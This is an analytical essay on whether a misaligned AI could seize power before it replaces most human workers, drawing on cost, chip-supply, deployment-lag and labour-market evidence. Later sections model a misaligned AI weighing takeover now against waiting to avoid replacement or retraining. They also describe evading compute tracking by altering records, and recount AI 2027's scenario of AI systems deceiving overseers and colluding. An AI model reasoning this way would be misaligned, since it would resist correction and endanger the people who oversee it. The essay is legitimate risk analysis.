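Today's AI is already far cheaper than people at most of the things it can do, unlike the AI in Kokotajlo's example. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks in a range of occupations. The people charged $24.79 per task on average, while the agents cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging would cost $50 to $100 if a software engineer did it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 did.

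Agents have also become much better at simple office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 such tasks. The best agent of 2024, GPT-4, had completed 43% of them, and Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%. A cheap model now does better than GPT-4 at about a hundredth of the cost.

But an employer also has to pay somebody to check the work. *Work Agents* (2026) cites evidence that two equally accurate agents can need very different amounts of human checking. Suppose a person would do a task for $25. An agent attempts it for $2, a person spends $10 worth of time checking the result, and 40% of the time the person has to do the whole task again. The average cost is then $22, only $3 less than before. Making the AI ten times cheaper would save another $1.80, whereas making it so reliable that nobody had to check or redo its work would save $20. For jobs like this, cost parity depends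 much more on reliability than on the price of computing.

Agents can also be good value on a small budget and poor value on a large one. METR (2026) tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. It gave AI agents up to $10,000 each. The better ones found a few improvements cheaply but soon had trouble finding more. Claude Opus 4.8 was better value than people up to a budget of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300. Two older models made no real progress. These limits depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. If people could make a 1% improvement for $1,000, the limit for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120.

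Costs can rise steeply near the limit of what a model can do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a 2025 METR chart to work out what models cost per hour of work they saved a software engineer, who would cost $120 an hour. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour. But GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit.

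Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. His method probably also overstates the cost. He divides the most a model is allowed to spend on any task by the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, but some of that budget pays for successes on much longer tasks. In reply to a related argument by Ord, Epoch AI said that high costs at the frontier do not last, because the same ability soon becomes cheaper. Both could be right, since *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026) describes a market in which older abilities rapidly lose value and the newest stay expensive.

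AI companies are willing to pay for the newest AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. METR values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the heaviest users' AI cost almost six times as much.

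Other firms have been less willing. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April. Uber then limited each employee's AI spending to $1,500 a month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). This supports part of Kokotajlo's argument. The most expensive AI goes first to the work its owners value most, and AI research, which could lead to takeover capability, ranks near the top.

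### Enough chips to go round

An AI can be cheaper than a worker and still be too scarce to replace many workers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, as its capacity grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, to 1.7 million. That is roughly $2 an hour for each chip.

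At that price, an AI that needed 20 chips would cost $40 an hour, the same as the worker in the example. But chipmakers had sold the equivalent of only about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If all of them ran this AI day and night, they could fill three million full-time jobs. Employers would bid against one another for the chips, so the AI would soon cost more than the worker again. By May 2026, chip rental prices had already risen about 30% that year, even though AI could not yet replace most workers.

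Current models need far fewer than 20 chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run seven million "digital workers", assuming it had about 480,000 H100s, or one chip for every 15 workers. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimated that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, which is six eight-hour days of work per day. The table shows how many H100s each estimate implies, including both ends of Epoch AI's very wide range.

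| Estimate | H100s for 10,000 workers | H100s for 100 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fewest workers per chip | 12,000 | 120 million |
| caseymilkweed | 1,700 | 17 million |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 700 | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, most workers per chip | 16 | 160,000 |

The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. On any of these estimates, running ten thousand AI workers would use less than 2% of it. Running a hundred million would need ten such centres on the central estimate, and six times all the chips sold by the end of 2025 on the least favourable one. More capable models might need more chips than these estimates imply.

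The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, it would reach the equivalent of 180 million H100s by the end of 2027. Epoch AI doubts that growth this fast can last, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Sustaining it would require AI to make the economy grow much faster. AI might therefore have to replace many workers before the industry could afford enough chips to replace most of them.

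The million-dollar-a-day AI would occupy about 20,000 chips, so all the chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have run about 1,000 copies. If the stock of chips kept tripling each year and costs kept falling at the rate Epoch AI measured, the number of copies it could run would grow perhaps 12- to 23-fold a year. (This estimate avoids counting better chips twice, once in the growing stock and again in the falling costs.) Replacing 1.5 billion workers would take 500 million copies running around the clock. At that rate, the world could run that many after four to five and a half years, about a year after the AI became as cheap as a $40 worker.

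### Whether a takeover could make do with a few copies

An AI that costs a great deal to train may cost very little to run, as Karnofsky assumes in his count of copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its computing power, with each copy thinking 50 times as fast as a person. If the first AI able to take over were this cheap to run, it would never be affordable for a takeover but too expensive for ordinary work.

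Hacking has followed this pattern so far. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the British AI Security Institute's hardest practice network typically cost about $11 an hour. The crucial ability is more likely to be expensive at first if it comes from letting a model think for a very long time, or from running thousands of attempts and keeping the best.

Kokotajlo's example also depends on the route to power. One AI adviser may be enough to steer a political faction, but automating research would probably take thousands of copies, as well as chips for their experiments. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's speedrun attempts, though METR thinks its agents used their chips inefficiently. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company should not run a digital researcher unless its ideas are better than the best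 human's, because every copy takes chips away from experiments. This goes too far, since OpenAI's agents save researchers a lot of time by writing code and fixing faults, even when the ideas come from humans.

Competition for chips would still be severe for an AI that needed very many of them. At 20,000 chips a copy, OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025 could have run about 80 copies, with nothing left for experiments. An AI that had to improve itself before it could take over would therefore first have to run on far fewer chips per copy, but it would not have to become cheap enough to use across the whole economy. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so even a few tens of thousands of copies would be a very large addition.

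High running costs would also make it harder for an AI to escape. Epoch AI calculates that five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, so an AI that needed 20,000 chips would have few places to steal them from. One copy of the million-dollar AI would take up about 3% of the largest known data centre, and somebody would be billed for it. AI companies track how their computing power is used. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026, it reported that the computing they used for one kind of training fell by 59% the following week, and that other models took up most of the freed capacity. An AI might get around this by altering the records, or by plotting during work its owners were already paying for. A model that ran on one or two chips could hide far more easily.

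People could also watch an expensive AI more closely. One per cent of its running cost would be $10,000 a day, enough to pay eight experts at METR's rate to watch one copy. Nobody can give cheap agents that much attention. In August, OpenAI's research organisation was already running three agent-workdays for every day its staff worked. The eight experts might still fail to understand an AI much cleverer than them, and a government developing one in secret might not hire them.

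### When cost delays displacement alone

High running costs could keep AI from replacing workers without preventing a takeover, if a few copies are enough and someone with a large budget chooses to run them. For example, a government might use a few extremely expensive systems as military strategists and come to rely on their advice. At recent rates of progress, AI would then have four or five years in which it could take over but could not replace most workers. A plan that took several years to carry out would use up much of that time.

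Cost would delay both takeover and the replacement of human labour if nobody could afford to train the AI, or if the AI had to do large-scale research, run on stolen chips or build robots before it could take over. The delay would still be shorter for takeover, which would need fewer copies of the AI. If the number of copies grew 12- to 23-fold a year, the world could run ten thousand copies three to four years before it could run a hundred million.

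So far, AI has usually been cheap by the time it could do a task at all, so Kokotajlo's million-dollar adviser looks less likely than it did in 2020. The shortage of chips is a better reason to expect AI to be able to seize power before it can replace workers across the economy, because it would limit how many workers AI could replace even if each copy cost less than a worker.

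## The gap between what AI could do and the jobs it has taken

Even if AI were cheap and chips were plentiful, employers would need time to replace their staff. They would have to reorganise the work, connect the AI to old software, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Meanwhile, AI companies would keep building stronger models. A misaligned AI might therefore seize power while most people still had jobs, even if AI had been able to do those jobs for years before it could take over.

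### Adding the lags

Kokotajlo's two timetables, which he drew up for growth and the point of no return, work just as well for jobs and takeover. In each case the date of the effect is the date of the capability plus its deployment lag:

- Date AI has displaced most labour = date of displacement capability + displacement lag
- Date AI has taken over = date of takeover capability + takeover lag

The displacement lag is the time between AI becoming able to replace human labour and actually replacing it. The takeover lag is the time a takeover would need if the AI began as soon as it could. If AI becomes able to replace human labour first, takeover would still happen first if the time between the two capabilities is shorter than the displacement lag minus the takeover lag.

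Suppose AI becomes able to replace most workers in 2028, but employers need eight years to replace them, so the jobs are lost in 2036. Suppose also that AI becomes able to seize power in 2031 and needs only one year to do it, so the takeover happens in 2032. AI is able to replace workers three years before it is able to seize power, but replacing them takes seven years longer, so the takeover happens four years before the job losses. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

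| Change to the example | AI has displaced most labour | AI has taken over | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2028 + 8 = 2036 | 2031 + 1 = 2032 | Takeover, by four years |
| Employers need only three years | 2028 + 3 = 2031 | 2031 + 1 = 2032 | Displacement, by one year |
| A takeover needs six years | 2028 + 8 = 2036 | 2031 + 6 = 2037 | Displacement, by one year |
| Takeover capability arrives in 2038 | 2028 + 8 = 2036 | 2038 + 1 = 2039 | Displacement, by three years |

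Displacement would happen over several years. If employers removed workers at a steady pace from 2028, they would be halfway through by 2032, and the takeover would happen in a world already in upheaval. If they instead spent the first five years on trials and made most of the cuts in the last three, hardly anybody would have lost a job by 2032.

The lag could also shrink as AI improves. Suppose the AI of 2028 takes eight years to install, but the AI of 2031 can learn a firm's systems by itself and takes two. Employers would finish installing AI in 2033 instead of 2036. A takeover in 2032 would still come first, but by one year instead of four.

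### Able to automate and having automated

Kokotajlo discussed this difference with Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher. Jenner was imagining AI that automated most tasks a remote expert can finish in a few days. He thought there was a good chance that even AI able to do months of work at a time could not easily take over the world, if people were very careful about how they used it.

Kokotajlo agreed that AI would be able to do most tasks that take a few days before it could do projects that take several months. But he predicted that by the time AI had actually automated most of the shorter tasks, it would already be able to do the longer projects and take over the world. He argued that automation takes time and a lot of tedious work, and that AI companies would not be open enough, or release their systems aggressively enough, for it to happen quickly.

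Jenner accepted the distinction and used it to separate AI research from the rest of the economy. He thought AI companies were much more likely to automate their own research in practice than a range of unrelated jobs. He expected each training run to cost more than the last, while the effort needed to use existing AI stayed about the same, so at some point a company would do better to make full use of the model it had, try many more ideas, and train the next one more efficiently. Jenner granted that if companies automated *only* AI research, the resulting progress would be abrupt in many ways.

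The lag between what AI can do and its use might therefore be months in AI research but years in other work. The rapid rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research work during 2026 fits this, although some of the increase must come from better models rather than faster adoption. A short lag inside AI laboratories also makes AI able to seize power sooner, which reduces any lead that its ability to replace human labour had.

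Jenner was unsure whether a company whose AI could earn hundreds of billions of dollars by doing other people's jobs would pursue that money or train a bigger model instead. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* expects companies to put off automating jobs outside AI research. It argues that the industry is small, that everyone serious about winning the race is trying to automate AI research, and that until this stops yielding progress there is little point in automating anything else, except to raise or earn money. That would explain why the only competent agents of 2025 wrote code. If this is right, AI is bad at some jobs only because nobody has tried very hard to train it for them, and it could learn them quickly once companies tried. But the exception for raising or earning money is large, because AI companies need ever more money to buy chips.

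### Capabilities and impact

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes *capabilities takeoff*, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence, from *impact takeoff*, which is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it. In economic terms, he would measure impact takeoff from when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output to when it has made growth roughly ten times faster.

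AI's capabilities could take off faster or slower than its economic impact. If regulations and safety concerns kept advanced AI out of most workplaces and eased only over decades, capabilities would take off quickly and impact slowly. If firms could adopt more advanced AI with less delay than earlier systems, impact would take off faster than capabilities. In Davidson's extreme case, regulations prevent AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned system suddenly disempowers humanity.

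He estimates that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. He counts AI as able to do a task once it would be profitable to adapt the work to AI and organisations could finish adapting it within a year if they made it a priority. Many organisations would have other priorities, so AI would take longer than three years to actually displace workers from these tasks.

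Davidson also expects AI to affect some fields faster than others, depending on regulation and how much scarce equipment each field needs. This matters for takeover because armies may adopt AI sooner than hospitals or schools. A government that feared a rival's AI could put its own AI into weapons and command systems within a few years, while most civilian employers were still running trials.

### How much work AI has taken so far

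By late 2026 AI had put few people out of work, even in the occupations where it was most useful. Programming is the clearest example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Using every generation of tools, up to agents that work unattended, raised commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, but raised the number of projects developers worked on by only 50% and the number of releases they published by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise.

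Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, far below the 0.7 that worried some forecasters of AI research. At that elasticity, if the two mattered equally, an unlimited supply of code would raise final output by only 26%. The estimate comes from tools whose work people had to check, so it may not hold for AI that can check its own work. The study also leaves out most of the software that firms write for their own use, where the benefits might be larger.

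Call centres look like an easier target, since a person costs $2 to $10 a call and an AI agent would cost pennies. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call centre employment has dropped 5.3% since its peak in December 2023. Employment has now fallen year on year for eight quarters, after no such falls from 2009 until this decline began. At the average pace so far, losing half the jobs would take more than 30 years, though the latest fall was the steepest. AI may also be moving some jobs abroad instead of eliminating them. Fortune (2026) described offshore call centres that were still growing, and quoted an economist who thinks firms can hire abroad more easily when software handles the language.

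*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread displacement across the American economy. The study used monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees. Total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 4%.

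Younger workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, leaving the exposed group 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing workers. AI could have caused much of the gap, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it did. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-standing mismatch of skills. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that researchers studying Denmark ruled out any effect above 2% on earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI.

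The unemployment rate is a poor guide to how many jobs AI has taken. The US rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). One reason is that the labour force shrank by a million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Statisticians don't count people who retire or stop looking for work as unemployed, so AI could take over a good deal of work in an ageing country without raising the rate.

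Productivity should be more revealing, because output per hour would rise sharply if AI were doing much of the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that American output per hour grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter alone, but quarterly figures are erratic, and the bureau's first estimate was 3.6%. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues would predict a fall like this if AI were replacing people, but the share was declining long before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence that AI is responsible.

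### How much of the gap is delay

Deployment lag explains only part of this gap. If an AI agent can't calm an angry customer or judge whether a program is ready for release, it can't yet do the whole job, and employers who keep their staff are not being slow to adopt it. *Where will call center workers go* gives this limitation as the main reason call centres still employ so many people. Several well-known companies dismissed their call-centre workers and soon had to rehire them. Customers also strongly prefer to deal with a person, which could delay automation even after the technology improves.

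Many AI tools do only some of the tasks in a job, so somebody has to redesign the rest of the job around them. An AI that could do everything a remote worker does might need only a login and a manager. The slow progress so far is therefore weak evidence of how long employers would take to adopt such an AI.

Causes of delay other than cost would remain. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) lists missing data, the need for other investments, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance. It suggests that the largest effects may come when firms reorganise whole workflows. Such reorganisation can take decades. American factories began to use electric motors in the 1880s, but most gained little until the 1920s, when they rearranged their buildings around many small motors instead of one large engine. Automating physical work would also require building the robots.

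*AI and the Two Margins of Work* compares the spread of AI with that of earlier technologies. After five to six years, between 39% and 45% of adults were using generative AI. The internet reached a similar share of households in five years, personal computers in 22 and electricity in 26. Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their workers have, as they did with electricity and the personal computer. These figures count users, most of whom still have their jobs. Displacing most labour within eight years, as in the worked example, would be extremely fast by historical standards.

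### Whether takeover has long lags too

The one-year takeover lag in the example is also an assumption. Some steps, such as breaking into a network, could take less than a day, but holding on to power would take longer. An AI that needed its own robots and power stations would face many of the physical delays that slow displacement, though it would have no customers to win over. It might also have to work in secret, which would rule out ordering a million robots. Even Cortés needed two years to conquer the Aztec Empire. An AI that had to build alliances or factories first could easily need six years, long enough for displacement to come first in the worked example.

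Slow adoption could delay takeover in another way, because the caution that keeps people in their jobs could also keep AI from controlling weapons. Suppose the AI could succeed only by turning an army's automated weapons against people, and the army did not put AI in charge of them until 2035. The AI would then be capable of takeover in 2035 instead of 2031, and the takeover would take effect in 2036, the same year as displacement.

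At the other extreme, a takeover might come before anyone had put the AI to work. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that some future kind of AI, unlike today's language models, could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with between zero and 30 person-years of research, which is at most a year's work for 30 people. Byrnes expects no deployment of such an AI before it takes over, even inside the company that built it, so even a very short delay in adoption would leave time for a takeover first. He acknowledges that this belief is unusual and very different from what has happened with language models, which have improved over several years of heavy use. The evidence on jobs can't test his view because it all comes from language models.

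### Slow adoption as protection and disguise

While employers hesitate to replace workers with AI, people still run the institutions that would have to resist a takeover, and governments have time to prepare. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Cotra recommended using the period before AI automates its own research for preparations that inherently take a long time. Replacing insecure equipment in power stations might be one.

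But defenders are slow to adopt AI too. If a hospital or ministry takes three years to install new security software, in 2031 it will be using AI from 2028 against attackers who have the latest AI. If AI's hacking ability kept growing for those three years at the rate AISI estimated in February, the attackers' AI could handle tasks about 200 times as long as the defenders' AI could. So although slow adoption is most protective when it keeps AI out of positions of command, it is most harmful when it keeps defenders from finding their own weaknesses.

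The gap might also slow AI progress, since companies that earn less from AI can buy fewer chips. So far investors have been willing to pay in advance. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, before any widespread gain in productivity. Even if investors cut back, takeover might still come before displacement. In the worked example, halving the pace of progress after 2028 would delay takeover capability from 2031 to 2034, and the takeover would then come in 2035, a year before displacement.

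A long lag is dangerous mainly because it hides how capable AI has become from anyone who watches only jobs or growth. AI made breakthroughs in mathematics and hacking in 2026, but an economist who saw low unemployment and ordinary productivity growth at the end of that year could reasonably have concluded that AI had changed little. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has developed dangerous capabilities. Voters who still have their jobs may also see less reason to demand action, so the waves of job loss that Erdil and Barnett expect might come too late to serve as a warning.

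Data from inside the AI companies would help, but it might not settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that experts make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same new data in opposite ways. It concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

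## Would an AI able to take over strike at once or gather influence slowly?

In the example of takeover in 2032 and mass job loss in 2036, the AI acts as soon as it can. If it waited five years, it would take over in 2037, after most people had lost their jobs. The preemption argument therefore works only if an AI able to take over does so early. An AI that held back might let people go on losing influence for years, and might even prefer to, since every decision people handed over would leave it less to seize.

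### What the AI would have to compare

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI choosing between its best plan for gaining power against people's wishes and the best thing it could do without such a plan. Its choice depends on how likely the plan is to work, how much the AI would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be with the alternative. He gives the example of an employee who considers stealing from her company. She could want the money and still decide against it because she fears prison, dislikes deceiving her colleagues or is happy enough in her job.

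An AI would weigh striking at once against gathering influence slowly only if it plans ahead, sticks to its plans and cares about results far enough in the future. Carlsmith finds the last condition the hardest to judge. Many tasks people give AI are short, but some, such as helping a company grow over five years, are long. Waiting makes all three conditions stricter. An AI that cares only about finishing this week's work has no reason to spend two years preparing, and an AI whose priorities shift with every update could not follow a secret plan for that long.

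In Carlsmith's view, the classic arguments for AI risk often leave out the comparison by starting from an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI would hardly need to worry about failing and could choose a route it didn't mind taking, so even a small benefit would be reason enough to act. It would also gain little by waiting. Timing matters most for an AI that would probably succeed but might fail. If capabilities grow in steps, the first AI with a serious chance of taking over will be in that position.

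### The price of waiting

Suppose an AI would succeed with probability 0.6 if it acted now, and 0.95 if it first spent two years gathering influence. Each year, however, its developers might replace it or retrain it to have different goals. If the yearly risk of this is *r*, the AI's overall chance of success if it waits is 0.95 × (1 − *r*)².

| Yearly risk of replacement or retraining | Chance of success after waiting | Better choice |
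|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | Wait |
| 15% | 0.69 | Wait |
| 25% | 0.53 | Strike now |
| 40% | 0.34 | Strike now |

The two choices are equally good when the yearly risk is about 20.5%. All these figures are invented, but they show that a modest change in how often developers replace their models can reverse the decision.

So far, replacement and a failed takeover have counted as equally bad for the AI. A failed takeover would probably be worse, because people might delete every copy of the AI and train its successors quite differently, whereas an ordinary replacement might share some of its goals. The worse failure is for the AI, the more reason it has to wait. If success is worth 1 to the AI, replacement 0 and a failed attempt −0.5, striking now is worth 0.6 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4. Waiting is worth about 0.52 even if the yearly risk of replacement is 25%, and it remains the better choice until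 that risk reaches about 34%.

The AI might also learn of a planned replacement in time to act first. Suppose this happens with half of all planned replacements, and that acting then has the same 0.6 chance of success as striking today. If the yearly risk of replacement is 25%, waiting would give the AI a total chance of about 0.67, compared with 0.53 if it had no warning and 0.6 if it struck now. Such an AI would be most dangerous shortly before its developers retired or retrained it.

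The third option is never to attempt a takeover. If the AI could peacefully obtain something it valued at 0.7, that would be better than striking now or waiting, whether the yearly risk of waiting was 15% or 25%. Whether any peaceful arrangement could be worth that much depends on the AI's goals. An AI that mainly wanted to do research might be almost content with a small share of the world's computers. But if an AI valued every computer equally, a 1% share would be worth only 0.01 to it. In either case, the AI would also have to trust people to let it keep what it had.

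### Dependence on human labour

An AI has a reason to wait if it still needs people to make its chips and run its power stations. How long this would hold it back depends on when AI becomes self-sufficient. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote at the start of 2026 that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thought AI could probably carry on for centuries if a plague killed everybody in early 2036.

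In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving, with a median of 50 years. He has reported on robots for years and found that they always take longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose sidewalk robots already delivered lunches reliably, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee expects that even after someone builds a humanoid robot as capable as a person, it will take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

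Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful almost at once, and manufacturers would then need only to build enough of them. She estimates that they already make thousands or tens of thousands a year, and that a reasonably large AI population would need millions of bodies. If manufacturers built 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have built five million after nine years and 100 million after a little over 13. Annual doubling is therefore roughly fast enough for Cotra's forecast, provided that the robots work. Lee doubts that they would, because robots lack the fine sense of touch of human hands and would be poor replacements for workers if their joints needed frequent replacement.

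They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee asked how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if all their workers disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, and suggested it could take decades. Cotra answered that companies would have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating the work would be profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. She also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, as living cells do. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might need decades.

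Even on Cotra's forecast, an AI would have to wait a long time for self-sufficiency. If it had a 15% risk each year of losing its goals, it would have about a 20% chance of keeping them for ten years and a 4% chance of keeping them for 20. Companies currently replace their models much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and announced in January 2026 that it was retiring the model from ChatGPT. If waiting for self-sufficiency was too risky, an AI could take control while people were still doing the physical work, which Cotra considers plausible, or make sure that its successors had the same goals.

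### Patience in AI 2027

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4, the system that surpasses human researchers in September 2027, does not try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain is about to let it design the next model. It builds that model, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests and gain power on its behalf. Being replaced would normally be the main danger of waiting, but Agent-4 can accept it because its replacement is designed to serve its interests.

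Agent-5 then waits too, making itself useful instead of risking a coup in December 2027. It mostly follows the rules and breaks them only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high wages, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

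China's leading AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, but the two systems agree to support each other against people. In 2029 they persuade both governments to replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. It could easily overpower humanity, but it waits "unusually long" because more power makes success more certain and people trust it more the longer nothing goes wrong. It kills almost everyone in mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its expansion.

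By then the AI risks very little by waiting, since nobody is trying to replace it. Waiting was much riskier in 2027, when OpenBrain's staff had found evidence that Agent-4 was working against them and the oversight committee voted only 6–4 to keep using it. If two members had changed their votes, waiting would have been a mistake for Agent-4. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the committee decides to slow down, and the developers find out what is wrong and build an AI that obeys them.

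The scenario also depends on robots arriving far sooner than Lee expects and somewhat sooner than Cotra does. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, hundreds of times more than current production. *AI 2027* explains the speed by having superintelligent AI convert existing factories, much as governments did during the Second World War. If the conversion took ten years instead of two, Consensus-1 or its successors would have to keep the secret for much longer, giving people more chances to discover it.

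### Reasons to act early

An AI's most direct reason to act early is that its owners want to replace it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a company whose AI shares only 40% of its goals will prefer one that shares 80%. The company can legally delete the first AI, and the police and courts would side with the company if the AI resisted. An AI that understood this would expect people to act against it sooner or later, and people would expect it to resist.

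They represent this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by acting against the other even though both would be better off if neither did. Each side can either attack (try to disempower the other permanently) or leave the other alone. Each cell lists the payoff to people first, then the payoff to the AI.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
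| People leave AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI's payoff is 1,000 if it attacks too and 0 if it leaves them alone. If people don't attack, its payoff is 5,000 if it attacks and 3,000 if it doesn't. The AI therefore does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true of people. This result follows from the assumption that attacking first is a large advantage, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the situation might be closer to a different game. They add that the AI need not attack immediately, because it can use the time to plan as long as it can still move first.

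An AI that waits might lose its chance to a rival. Suppose another misaligned AI has a 10% chance each year of taking over first. If the waiting AI also faces a 15% yearly risk of being replaced, this would cut its chance of success after waiting from 0.69 to 0.56, and striking now would become the better choice. Rivals might instead make a deal, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*, but each would then have to trust an AI with different goals and share the gains with it.

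Defences could also improve. Carlsmith notes that by the time the first superintelligent AI arrives, developers will already have used slightly weaker AI to strengthen their security and monitor the new system, and rival companies' AI will be improving too. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a world with technology as advanced as the scenario describes in 2030 should also have much better air filtration and early detection of new diseases, so the attack that ends the scenario might well fail.

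With better defences, two years of preparation might raise the AI's chance of success only to 0.7. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if its yearly risk of being replaced were below about 7%. But the defenders have to build these defences without relying on the AI they are guarding against, and in *AI 2027* they take its advice on almost everything. Carlsmith thinks people may well avoid a world in which a single AI can overpower everyone else, but doubts that they can do so without help from other powerful AIs. Those AIs might join forces against people, or each might stop taking orders.

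Frequent replacement gives an AI a reason to act sooner, but in the simple model it still helps people. When the yearly risk of being replaced rises from 15% to 25%, the AI strikes now instead of waiting, and its chance of winning falls from 69% to 60%. If it fails, people also learn of the danger while they can still respond. However, replacing the AI does no good if the next one has the same fault, which is quite likely when both are trained in the same way.

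### Peace through trade and law

An AI might never attack if it had more to gain from peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Threats of punishment do little to deter an AI that already expects people to delete it. A right not to be switched off would not be credible on its own, because people could withdraw it whenever it became inconvenient. The proposed rights would let AIs trade with people, and since trade benefits both sides, both would have a reason to keep it going. For instance, people might give an AI computing time in exchange for a new cancer treatment, and the AI could use that time for its own purposes.

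An agreement not to attack is much harder to enforce than a contract for a cancer treatment, because if the AI attacked, there might be nobody left to take it to court. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on many small bargains whose total value exceeds what either side could win by force. In their numerical example, each side gains 4 from every round of trade, so three rounds are worth 12 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 10.

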